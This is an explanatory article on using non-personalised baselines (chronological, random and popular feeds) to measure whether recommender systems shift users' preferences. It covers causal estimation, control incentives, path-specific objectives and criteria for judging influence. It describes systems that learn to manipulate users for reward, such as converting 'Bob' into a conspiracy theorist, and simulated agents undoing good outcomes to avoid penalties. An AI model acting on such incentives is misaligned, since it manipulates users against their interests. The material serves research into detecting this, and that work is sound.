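# Using non-personalised baselines to detect AI systems shifting user preferences

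## What a non-personalised baseline is and why one is needed

A recommender system is software that selects which posts, videos, films or products a person sees, and in what order. On most large platforms it is personalised, meaning that its output depends on data about the individual user, such as past clicks. A non-personalised baseline is a comparison condition in which no algorithm fits the output to the individual, such as a feed of posts from followed accounts with the newest first, or items drawn at random. Researchers compare the two to estimate how personalisation affects people, particularly whether it changes what they want or only finds what they already wanted. The question also arises for conversational assistants that remember their users, but most of the methods come from research on feeds.

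### How a recommender system works

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes the design that the large platforms share. No platform can score billions of posts each time someone opens the app, so a fast first step (candidate generation) cuts them down to a few hundred. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, as measured by clicks, likes, replies and watch time. It bases these predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts. The system ranks the posts by these predictions, records what the user does with them, and uses that record in the next round of predictions. This behavioural record soon outweighs all other data about the user. By the essay's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses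 to more than half a million videos.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommender code, so outsiders can follow its steps in more detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 version assembles a feed in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The recommender gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and predicts 15 probabilities for each, such as the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. It scores each post with a weighted sum of those probabilities, then adjusts the score for other factors.

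The weights a platform gives to different kinds of engagement can change which post ranks first. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X's 2023 system gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5, and the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Suppose one hypothetical post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while another has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like. Under the 2023 weights they score 0.32 and 0.22, so the first post ranks higher. With the reply at 5.0 and the like still at 0.5, they score 0.15 and 0.175, so the second ranks higher. "Engagement" covers whichever actions the platform's engineers have decided to count, and a rise in it means that people are doing more of those actions.

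### Why rising engagement is ambiguous

Suppose a user clicks on 5 of every 100 recommended posts in January and 8 of every 100 in June. The system may have learned that the user already liked cycling and started recommending cycling posts. It may have informed the user by showing them a cycling channel that would have appealed to them at any time, and they now look out for its videos. Or months of cycling posts may have made an indifferent user keen on cycling. The click record looks the same in all three cases. A single recommendation can even have all three effects, since platforms deliberately show people unfamiliar kinds of content to find out whether they are interested, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that this may also lead them to acquire new interests.

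Engagement metrics don't help separate the cases, because they don't count a change in preferences as either good or bad. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

Careful modelling reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), most of them from Netflix, fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million of the company's users. They estimated that engagement would fall by 16% if random titles replaced the personalised ones, by 12% if the most popular titles did, and by 4% under a personalisation method Netflix used about a decade earlier. They also asked why users who receive a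 recommendation for a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who does not. Users' existing inclination to watch the title accounted for 51.3% of the gap. Another 41.9% arose because the recommendation had a larger effect on the users who received it than it would have had on others, and the remaining 6.8% was the effect that showing the title would have on anybody.

These figures seem to support the view that personalisation mostly finds tastes users already have, but the model infers those tastes from viewing history, which earlier recommendations helped to produce. A taste created by last year's recommendations would therefore count as an existing one this year. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value of personalisation to users.

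The best-known statement of the worry that systems change users' tastes comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that the way to maximise clicks is to change users so that they become easier to predict. A user who clicks on one topic nearly every time is easier to serve than one who might click on any of ten. An algorithm that tries many things and keeps whatever raises its reward could therefore drift towards narrowing users' interests, without anyone having designed it to. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that theory and simulations suggest that recommenders learn to make users "more predictable in their content consumption decisions". Russell added, as common sense, that people with extreme views are more predictable, so one would expect polarisation.

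This is a hypothesis to be tested, and Russell treated it as one in the testimony, adding that the platforms' secrecy ruled out the large-scale experiments that could test it. In support, he cited a simulation study he had co-written with Carroll and colleagues, which says that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Five months later, the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) dropped the caution and asserted that recommenders learn to manipulate people and polarise societies. The evidence he had cited does not support such an unqualified claim.

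*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a sceptical 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from doing so would be lost in random noise and in the much larger gain from matching people's current tastes. It also objects that telling someone about a new channel is not the same as changing what they want. The noise is certainly large. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with little more than 5%. That makes a small change in a user's predictability hard for an algorithm to detect and exploit, but it also leaves a lot of room for improvement, so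 the figures don't show whether existing systems change preferences. Finding out requires measuring how people change with the personalised system and how they change without it.

### Exposure, behaviour and preference

Such a measurement can be of exposure, behaviour or preference. Exposure is the content a system shows a user. Behaviour is what the user then does, such as clicking, watching, replying or buying. Preference is how much the user values one option over another at a given time.

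Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from people's choices or answers to questions. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the weaknesses of both methods. People misreport what they like, and the wording of a question can sway them. Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how rationally the person chooses. Preferences also shape behaviour, but people often do something first and come to like it afterwards. A change in clicks may therefore come before a change in preference, follow from one, or occur without any.

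An audit of a news app shows how much these measures can differ. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, linked the declared interests of 1,583 users to six months of logs, with about 95,000 recommended items and 17,500 clicks. Users' recommendation lists contained only 11.29% of the articles they clicked on the same day, compared with 9.13% expected by chance from that day's pool of articles. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headline modules and category tabs. Declared interests matched actual reading better than chance but covered only part of what people read most. Among users with enough data to compare, reading was concentrated in fewer categories than the recommendations were, so judging their reading by the recommendation lists would have made it seem more varied than it was. The audit covered only one app and sorted articles only by category and publisher,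 and a click does not show that the user read the whole article.

In an algorithm audit, researchers give a system inputs and record its outputs. Most audits measure only exposure. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes the common sock-puppet version, in which scripts imitate users and researchers record the recommendations each script receives. This method can show that a platform offers different content to accounts with different histories, but it can't show a preference shift because scripts have no preferences.

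### What each baseline takes away

Researchers have several candidates for the comparison condition, and they are far from interchangeable.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) | Algorithmic ranking, and posts from accounts the user does not follow | The user's choice of accounts, which earlier recommendations may have shaped; an advantage for accounts that post often |
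| Random items | Any fitting to the user, and any favour for popular items | The mix of content in the catalogue; the app itself and its design |
| Most popular items | Any fitting to the individual | A push towards whatever the crowd already likes, including items that personalised feeds made popular |
| Fresh account (no history) | Personalisation from past behaviour | Language, location and device; new personalisation from the first click onwards |
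| The user's own starting preferences | Nothing from the feed: the comparison is with the same person earlier | Every ordinary change of mind, which then looks like the system's work |
| No system at all | The feed, the app and the time spent on it | Whatever the person does instead, which may include other recommenders |

A feed's label can mislead researchers about whether it is personalised. In the European Union, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling, so a baseline should be available on all of them. But many people would take X's "Following" tab for a chronological feed, and NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches Following Feed On X* reports that X's AI model Grok now ranks it by what it predicts will interest the user, with the time-ordered version available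 from a menu. Social Media Today adds that X switched the ranking on automatically for everyone with the latest version of the app. A researcher who used the tab's default setting as a baseline would be comparing one personalised feed with another.

A fresh account works as a non-personalised baseline only briefly, because platforms rely on language, location and demographics only until they have a new user's behaviour to learn from. Platforms also change over time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits more than three and a half years after its reference study, had trouble reproducing them, and found different platform behaviour. A baseline recorded in one year is therefore a poor comparison for a personalised feed recorded in another, and the two should be recorded at the same time.

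Simulations usually use random items as the baseline. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare against a person who could take in all available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. No such person exists, so they use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. They also consider using the user's starting preferences as the baseline, but call this proposal "very crude", since people change their minds anyway. A system that kept everyone's tastes fixed would match this baseline perfectly, and they do not want such a system.

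The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. In the Netflix estimates, personalisation appears to be worth 16% of engagement against random titles but 12% against popular ones. A list of popular titles would have achieved the four-point difference without any data about the individual.

### A worked example

Suppose that researchers assign users by lottery to a personalised feed or to a random one, and ask everyone before and after how interested they are in gardening, on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers here are invented. In the personalised group, average interest rises from 4.0 to 6.0. In the baseline group it rises from 4.0 to 5.2, perhaps because spring has arrived. The raw drift is 2.0 points and the natural drift, meaning the change under the baseline, is 1.2. Subtracting one from the other gives the induced preference shift:

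(6.0 − 4.0) − (5.2 − 4.0) = 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8

Without the baseline group, an auditor would have attributed all 2.0 points to the system, two and a half times the induced shift of 0.8. The size of the induced shift also depends on the baseline chosen. If gardening were in fashion, a feed of the most popular items might have taken its users from 4.0 to 5.8, and the induced shift relative to that feed would have been 0.2. Both 0.8 and 0.2 would be correct, each for its own baseline.

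The researchers also had good reason to ask a question instead of counting clicks. The personalised group's feed contained more gardening posts, so that group would probably have clicked on more of them whether or not anyone's interest had grown. The 0.8-point difference is an average, so it could mean that every user moved 0.8 points more than under the baseline, or that one in five moved 4 points more and the rest moved no more than under the baseline.

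The lottery shows that some difference between the two feeds caused the 0.8, but not which one. The personalised feed may have carried more or better gardening posts, or kept people in the app longer. Some users may have learned that there were allotments nearby without their tastes changing. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary these factors separately.

We also can't tell from the number whether the system's training rewarded it for shifting interests (a control incentive) or the shift was a by-product of predicting the next click. Carroll and colleagues note that even recommenders that optimise only for the immediate response can influence users in undesirable ways. Reading the code may not help much. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 release defaulted to zero, with the real values set elsewhere, so readers could see which kinds of engagement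 the system predicted but not which it rewarded.

Whether users welcome the shift is a separate question. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. One user may be delighted to have taken up gardening, while another may enjoy it just as much but resent having been steered there without noticing. Both would contribute the same amount to the 0.8, so the researchers would have to ask them how they feel about the change.

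## Theory: what a comparison with a baseline can and cannot identify

### The quantity and its assumptions

The gardening example produced an induced preference shift of 0.8 points. In general terms, let θ(P) be how much a person would value something at the end of a study after using the personalised system, and let θ(B) be how much the same person would value it after using the baseline. The induced shift is the difference between the two averages:

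Δ = E[θ(P)] − E[θ(B)]

E is the expected value, or average, over everyone the study is about. Nobody can spend the same six months with both feeds, so researchers can never observe both outcomes for the same person. Instead, they compare a group that used one feed with a group that used the other. How well the difference between the groups' average answers estimates Δ depends on how the researchers formed the groups, whether the groups affected each other, and how the researchers measured preferences.

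Researchers assign people to feeds by lottery so that the groups are alike at the start. If users picked their own feeds, those who chose personalisation might be people whose interests were already growing. The lottery makes the starting averages equal apart from chance, so comparing the final scores (6.0 − 5.2) gives the same 0.8 as comparing the changes. Dropouts can make the groups differ again. If the least interested users get bored with a random feed and leave the study, those who remain will be keener than average, and the comparison will understate the shift.

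Each person's outcome must also depend only on their own feed, which is rarely quite true on a platform. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender as a causal graph in which a user's recommendations depend on all users' data, and a user's ratings may also depend on other users' feedback. Suppose people with the personalised feed talk about gardening to friends in the baseline group, and this raises the baseline group from 5.2 to 5.5. The measured difference falls to 0.5, although the system has now influenced more people. A baseline of the most popular items is particularly prone to this problem, because the personalised group's clicks help determine what is popular. Researchers can limit this spillover by assigning everyone in a town or circle of friends to the same feed. But this won't capture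 everything that would happen if the whole platform switched, since the people who make the posts would adapt too.

The measure of preference must work the same way in both groups. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. They view a medical treatment more favourably if they hear its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, and their answers depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Subtraction removes these distortions if they are equally large in both groups, but they may not be if the feed itself changes how people answer. After months of excellent gardening videos, someone may reserve a 7 for a stronger interest than before. If the personalised group has become half a point stricter, a true shift of 0.8 will look like 0.3.

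A measured preference can also reflect beliefs, moods and passing states such as hunger, as well as taste. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that methods for learning what people want from their feedback pick up all of these, so they use the term "cognitive state" rather than "preferences". Telling both groups the same facts before the test, such as where the nearest allotments are, would remove some of the differences caused by beliefs.

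An average can hide shifts in opposite directions. If the system moved half of its users up by 2 points and the other half down by 2, Δ would be zero even though its users' preferences had moved apart. Carroll and colleagues' formal definition of influence avoids this problem because it counts any difference between the probability distributions of people's preferences over time with and without the system. In practice, researchers can compare the spread of answers in the system and baseline groups as well as the averages. But even the full distributions don't reveal which individuals the system moved, because each person appears in only one of them.

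### Different menus and a common test menu

Many studies have click records but no survey answers. Clicks depend on both the person and the items on offer, and a personalised feed offers different items from its baseline.

A user's clicks can differ between two feeds even when their tastes are the same. Suppose a user always clicks on 10% of gardening posts and 5% of football posts. A personalised feed that shows them 80 gardening posts and 20 football posts gets 8 gardening clicks and 1 football click. A random feed that shows them 20 gardening posts and 80 football posts gets 2 gardening clicks and 4 football clicks. Gardening makes up 89% of the clicks on the first feed and 33% on the second. Different tastes can also produce the same number of clicks. A user who saw only 40 gardening posts, but had come to click on 20% of them, would also make 8 gardening clicks.

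Dividing clicks by posts shown gives the right answer here, 10% on both feeds, only because the example treats all gardening posts as interchangeable. Suppose the user clicks on 15% of posts about vegetables and 5% of posts about lawns, and the catalogue has equal numbers of each. The random feed will get a click rate of 10%. A personalised feed that has learned to show only the vegetable posts will get 15% with no change in the user's taste, because the system has become better at choosing posts. Sharma and colleagues build the underlying problem into their model, where a user's true initial preferences cover every item but are unobserved, and every item that the system did not recommend counts as "unrated".

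Researchers can get round this by giving both groups the same test menu at the end of the study. It might contain 50 gardening posts and 50 football posts, in the same order and on the same screen, with no algorithm choosing any of them for the user. If C(M, θ) is the number of gardening clicks that people with preferences θ make on menu M, the usual comparison is

C(personalised menu, θ(P)) − C(baseline menu, θ(B)),

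in which both the menu and the preferences may differ. The test menu turns this into

C(test menu, θ(P)) − C(test menu, θ(B)),

in which only the people differ. With unchanged tastes and an even mix of vegetables and lawns, each group would average 5 gardening clicks. If the personalised feed had raised its users' click rate on such posts to 14%, they would average 7.

The posts on the test menu should be new to everyone. If the personalised group has already seen half of the gardening posts, they may skip those for that reason alone. People can also tire of a subject for a while without losing their taste for it. The test also exposes people to content, so it should be short, and the recommender should not learn from it.

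A fixed test doesn't remove the need for a control group, because the same person can answer the same question differently at different times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of three to five sessions, with six questions repeated in every session. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated question around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. An auditor who tested only the users of a personalised feed, in January and again in June, would therefore find many changed answers even if the feed had no effect. The rate may be different for questions about films or news, so the auditor needs a baseline group that takes the same test twice to know what rate to subtract.

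### Effects and incentives

Even an accurate measurement of Δ does not show whether the system has a control incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains in causal terms that a system has such an incentive over a variable when it can affect its own reward through that variable. A recommender can have an incentive to change preferences without learning how to act on it, and it can also change preferences by accident.

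Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove any incentive for a system to influence users' preferences. Preferences are their main example of delicate state, meaning a part of the world that is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm by acting on it deliberately). They prefer removing the incentive to rewarding the system for producing the right preferences, because someone would then have to write down which preferences are right.

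Causal influence diagrams show where an incentive can arise. They have nodes for the system's decision, its reward and the relevant features of the world, with arrows running from causes to effects. In a simple diagram of a recommender, one arrow runs from the recommendation to today's click. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's later preferences, and a third runs from those preferences to later clicks. In a diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control a variable is possible if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to the reward through that variable. The user's later preferences lie on such a path because they affect later clicks, which count towards the reward. An incentive to control them is therefore possible even if the reward's definition doesn't mention preferences.

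The proposed objective removes the path from the training calculation but not from the real world. The system evaluates each action using the preferences the user would be expected to have under some default action, instead of those the evaluated action would produce. Suppose a recommender chooses between two posts, and its reward is the number of clicks over two days. The familiar post has a 30% chance of a click today and leaves tomorrow's chance at 30%. The taste-shaping post has a 20% chance today but raises tomorrow's to 60%. Under the default, tomorrow's chance is 30%.

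- Ordinary objective: the familiar post is worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 clicks and the taste-shaping post 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the system picks the taste-shaping post.
- Path-specific objective: the familiar post is still worth 0.6, but the taste-shaping post is worth only 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the system picks the familiar one.

This does not require the system to keep preferences constant or to ignore changes that have already happened. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into the river. With the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long path because it evaluates the short one as if the person were still there. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the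 short path. Similarly, a recommender trained in this way would serve a user's new interest in gardening, but its objective would assign no value to creating that interest.

The designer still has to estimate what preferences would be under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, such as random recommendations. If that is impossible, the designer can assume a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze them at their current values.

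Beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't identify the path-specific effect, which limits the method's use for auditing incentives by experiment. Suppose a recommendation makes a user spend more time in the app, and the extra time leads to more clicks and also changes later preferences. To calculate the objective, we would need the clicks of someone who spends the longer time in the app but whose preferences have developed as if they had spent the shorter time. No experiment can put one person in both conditions. A programmer can do this in a simulation, because they know the equations and can rerun the same simulated user.

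Despite this limit, a lottery can identify Δ, the total effect of a personalised system on preferences, over any number of months if the assumptions above hold. But it can't show how much of the system's reward comes from changing preferences. Evidence about incentives therefore has to come mostly from the training objective and a causal diagram of the training process. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that it is often unclear which diagram is correct for a particular system.

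The other limit is that preferences can shift even without an incentive to shift them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated recommender whose users, by assumption, became more interested in whatever they were shown. The objective slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions, but concede that stability is hard to prove. They also note that it could fail if the content that most interests someone, given their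 current views, happens to radicalise them.

Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it changes how preferences evolve, even if by accident. This definition is closer to what a baseline comparison measures. But it also means that a system can have an incentive to influence users even if it gains nothing from their changed preferences, so readers need to know which definition a study uses.

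### Choosing the default

Both the measured shift and the path-specific objective depend on what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have compared several ways to define this in work on side effects, the things an agent might break on the way to a goal. One remedy subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for every departure from a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes three baselines: the starting state (the world when the agent started), inaction (the world if the agent had never acted) and stepwise inaction (the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action).

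The starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines each correspond to a possible study of preferences, and the results can differ widely. Suppose three groups start with an average interest in gardening of 4.0. A year later, people who used a personalised feed throughout average 7.0, people who used a non-personalised feed throughout average 5.0, and people who used the personalised feed for eleven months and the non-personalised feed for the twelfth average 6.8. The personalised feed's users have shifted by 3.0 points relative to the starting state, 2.0 relative to inaction, and 0.2 relative to stepwise inaction.

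The starting-state figure includes 1.0 point of natural drift. Using this baseline as a training target can also give a system an incentive to prevent natural change. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for irreversible departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it. A recommender with the same kind of penalty might keep serving cartoons to a teenager who was about to outgrow them.

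Inaction avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi without the agent. But it can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In another simulation, an agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid a penalty for changing that outcome. By analogy, a maths tutor penalised for departing from the inaction baseline might get a pupil to enjoy algebra and then have a reason to undo that change.

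Stepwise inaction removes that incentive by penalising each change only once, but the baseline then includes the effects of everything the agent has already done. In the gardening example, a system could move people by 0.2 points a month for years without showing a large stepwise shift. Experiments that recruit existing users and switch off personalisation for half of them resemble this baseline. They measure the effect of continuing with the system but miss any effect that earlier use had on both groups. To get the 2.0-point figure, researchers would have to assign people to groups when they first joined. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that the stepwise comparison misses delayed effects unless both branches run on for some time after the action. A study that tests people the day after switching off personalisation would miss them too.

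Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that undoing an effect is sometimes desirable. Their example is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. Likewise, a chatbot that accidentally made a user anxious about their health should try to reverse the effect, but a stepwise penalty gives it no reason to. Lindner et al. conclude that none of the existing baselines allows desirable undoing while preventing the undesirable kind.

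They also object that inaction isn't always safe. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash. For feeds, doing nothing is hard even to define. A recommender that took no action would show a blank screen, and its users would go elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues assume in their mathematics that a do-nothing policy exists, but admit that it is hard to specify in practice. In their clickbait example, the default is the news that a system based on upvotes would recommend, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

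Chance also complicates the comparison. In *SafeLife*, a simulated environment for studying side effects, the same starting point can lead to many outcomes. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) therefore treats the inaction baseline as a distribution, and compares many runs with the agent to many runs without it. People's tastes are at least as unpredictable, so one user who switches off personalisation for a month and finds that their interests have changed has learned very little about the system.

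No technical argument settles which baseline is right, because each assumes that something different was already acceptable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this point about environments in general. For preferences, the starting state is a sensible baseline if users' tastes were fine when they arrived, and inaction is sensible if their tastes would have developed well without the system. The best baseline may also be another kind of help, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it could be a human tutor. Comparing an AI tutor with no tutor would mostly show the effect of teaching in general.

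### Whose preferences count

A large and well-measured shift may still be welcome. Someone has to judge whether it is unwanted, and the people best placed to judge may have different views before and after the shift. Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which a person's reward function (a numerical score for each thing the system might do) can change, and the system can influence the change.

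In their central example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. The ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracies at −100. As a conspiracy theorist he scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown conspiracies at 100. Consider three steps, starting with the ordinary Bob:

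- If the ordinary Bob judges all three steps, never showing the material scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and always showing it scores −300.
- If the converted Bob judges all three, never showing it scores −300 and always showing it scores 300.
- If Bob judges each step as the person he is at the time, never showing it scores 30 and always showing it scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

The last of these is the natural criterion for a recommender that adds up engagement as it comes in, and it favours converting Bob, because the old Bob has only one bad day and the new Bob can then have any number of good ones.

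Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off assumes that 100 points for the converted Bob are worth as much as 100 for the ordinary Bob, and there is no agreed way to check this. Letting the ordinary Bob protect himself by scoring the material at −1,000 would not help, because the converted Bob could then raise his own score to match, and so on without end.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria across several examples. The table shows the results for Bob and for Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does not act on it. If the system pushed him into poetry, he would come to hate life as a poet.

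| Criterion | Whose scores count | Make Bob a conspiracy theorist? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Yes | No |
| Final | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial | The person at the start | No, but would keep him one if he started as one | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but preferences must evolve as they would have without the system | No | No |
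| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | No, but would keep him one if he were one already | Yes |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | No | No |

Judging a system by the user's final preferences is the most permissive rule, since it rewards the system for changing users so that they approve of what it did. Judging it by their initial preferences seems to protect users from this, but it holds them to what they wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them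 on his own.

Judging by counterfactual preferences seems to fit a baseline comparison best. Carroll and colleagues put both the path-specific objective and the method from the 2022 study of induced shifts by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues in this category. This approach protects the ordinary Bob, but it fails Derek because he would still want to be a poet if left alone, so his counterfactual self approves of every push towards a life that he will hate. It also rules out helping people to develop better preferences than they would have reached without the system.

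No planning horizon removes every kind of influence. Making the system short-sighted is a common suggestion, and it works for Bob. Converting him doesn't increase the system's reward until the third step, so a system that looks only one step ahead won't try to convert him. But clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it. A system that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

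The two criteria that get both cases right do so by forbidding almost everything. Diana's case shows why this is a problem. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has been moving for a while she is glad of them, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob, so unambiguous desirability forbids the nudge just as it forbids the conspiracy theories, and the real-time criterion allows both. Anyone who thinks the nudge should be allowed and the conspiracy theories should not must be relying on something that isn't in the numbers.

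A study could measure the same shift, Δ, for a feed that turned people into conspiracy theorists as for an app that got them to exercise. In both cases, people could also regret the prospect of the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

### Legitimate influence

Much deliberate shaping of preferences is uncontroversial. Kanwal and Tran trace the case for it to Aristotle, who held that moral education should train people's desires through habit. They also point to modern schools that try to instil fairness and tolerance, and to health campaigns that try to make smoking less attractive. Few people like olives or opera at first, and those who come to love them seldom feel wronged. Influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots, so a rule that treated every induced shift as harmful would count their intended effects as harm.

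A further objection to treating the baseline as neutral is that the preferences people would have had without the system might be more distorted than the ones they have with it. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship that traces many existing preferences about work, care and risk to unequal power.

Philosophers have proposed tests for telling good influence from bad, mostly in debates about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forbidding any option. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing how people judge, and proposes that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Pettigrew's test is harder for a manipulative nudge to pass, but it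 would also rule out many acquired tastes, because people who haven't acquired a taste often see no point in it.

Researchers can use a baseline to flag a shift for review without claiming that the shift is bad. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about physical side effects: a departure from the baseline may be negative, neutral or positive, and we can't tell which from its size alone. If its assumptions hold, the comparison does establish that the system affected users' preferences. A reviewer can then set aside changes that would have happened anyway and examine how this one came about, for example whether people learned something new or simply saw the same message many times.

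The experiment can also give the reviewer better evidence than users' approval alone. Because a lottery assigns users to the two groups, the baseline users are a fair sample of what the personalised users would have been like without the system. Researchers can describe the shift to both groups and ask what they think of it. If the personalised users are happy with their new interest and the baseline users would be glad to acquire it, the case for concern is weak. If the baseline users are appalled, the reviewer has a version of Bob's problem. Neither result is conclusive, as Derek's case shows, but researchers could not learn the baseline users' views if everyone on the platform had the personalised feed.

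A baseline is also useful when preferences appear not to have changed. Suppose that interest in gardening stays at 4.0 among people with a personalised feed but rises from 4.0 to 5.2 in the baseline group. A before-and-after study of the personalised users would find no change. The comparison gives an induced shift of −1.2, because the system prevented the rise in interest that similar people showed without personalisation.

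## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

With real users, researchers can check whether a model predicts the next click, but a model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about what people want. In a simulation, the programmer writes down each user's preferences and the rule by which they change, so researchers can measure how far off an estimate is. They can also run the same simulated user through the same period twice, once with the personalised system and once with the baseline. However, the results depend heavily on the rule the programmer chooses for how preferences change.

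### Estimating preferences from menus and choices

In their 2022 study of induced shifts, Carroll and colleagues aimed to predict, before a platform launches a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. Their method uses only the menus the platform offered and the items people chose, which platforms already record. They tested it on simulated users so that they could compare its estimates with their true preferences.

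Each simulated user has a hidden preference vector u, and each item has a vector x, both of length 1. The item's value to the user is the dot product u·x. The experiments use two dimensions, so a preference is a direction on a circle and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a user whose preference points to 130°, an item at 130° has a value of 1, an item at 190° has a value of 0.5, and an item at 310°, directly opposite, has a value of −1.

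At each step the recommender offers a menu and the user picks one item from it. A formula called the choice model gives the probability of each pick:

P(x) ∝ m(x) · e^(β u·x)

Here m(x) is the item's share of the menu, and β describes how consistently people choose what they value. If β is 0, they pick in proportion to what is on offer, and if it is large, they nearly always pick their favourite. The method has to assume this formula in advance, because inferring preferences from choices requires a model of how preferences produce choices.

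The researchers then train a neural network on past menus and choices. At each step the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences, and the choice model turns this into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next menu. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the actual choices. The training data include neither the true preferences nor the rule by which they change. The network has to learn that rule implicitly, because predicting a user's sixth choice from the first five requires accounting for how their preferences have changed.

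The researchers predict the effect of a new recommender by running the model forward. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender produces a menu, and the model draws a simulated choice. They add the menu and the choice to the user's history and repeat the process, then average over many runs. Earlier recommendations may already have shifted these users' tastes at the start of the simulation. To estimate how a user would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning, the researchers use a second network to infer the user's starting preferences from later choices, then run the simulation forward from there. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the predictions for a new recommender.

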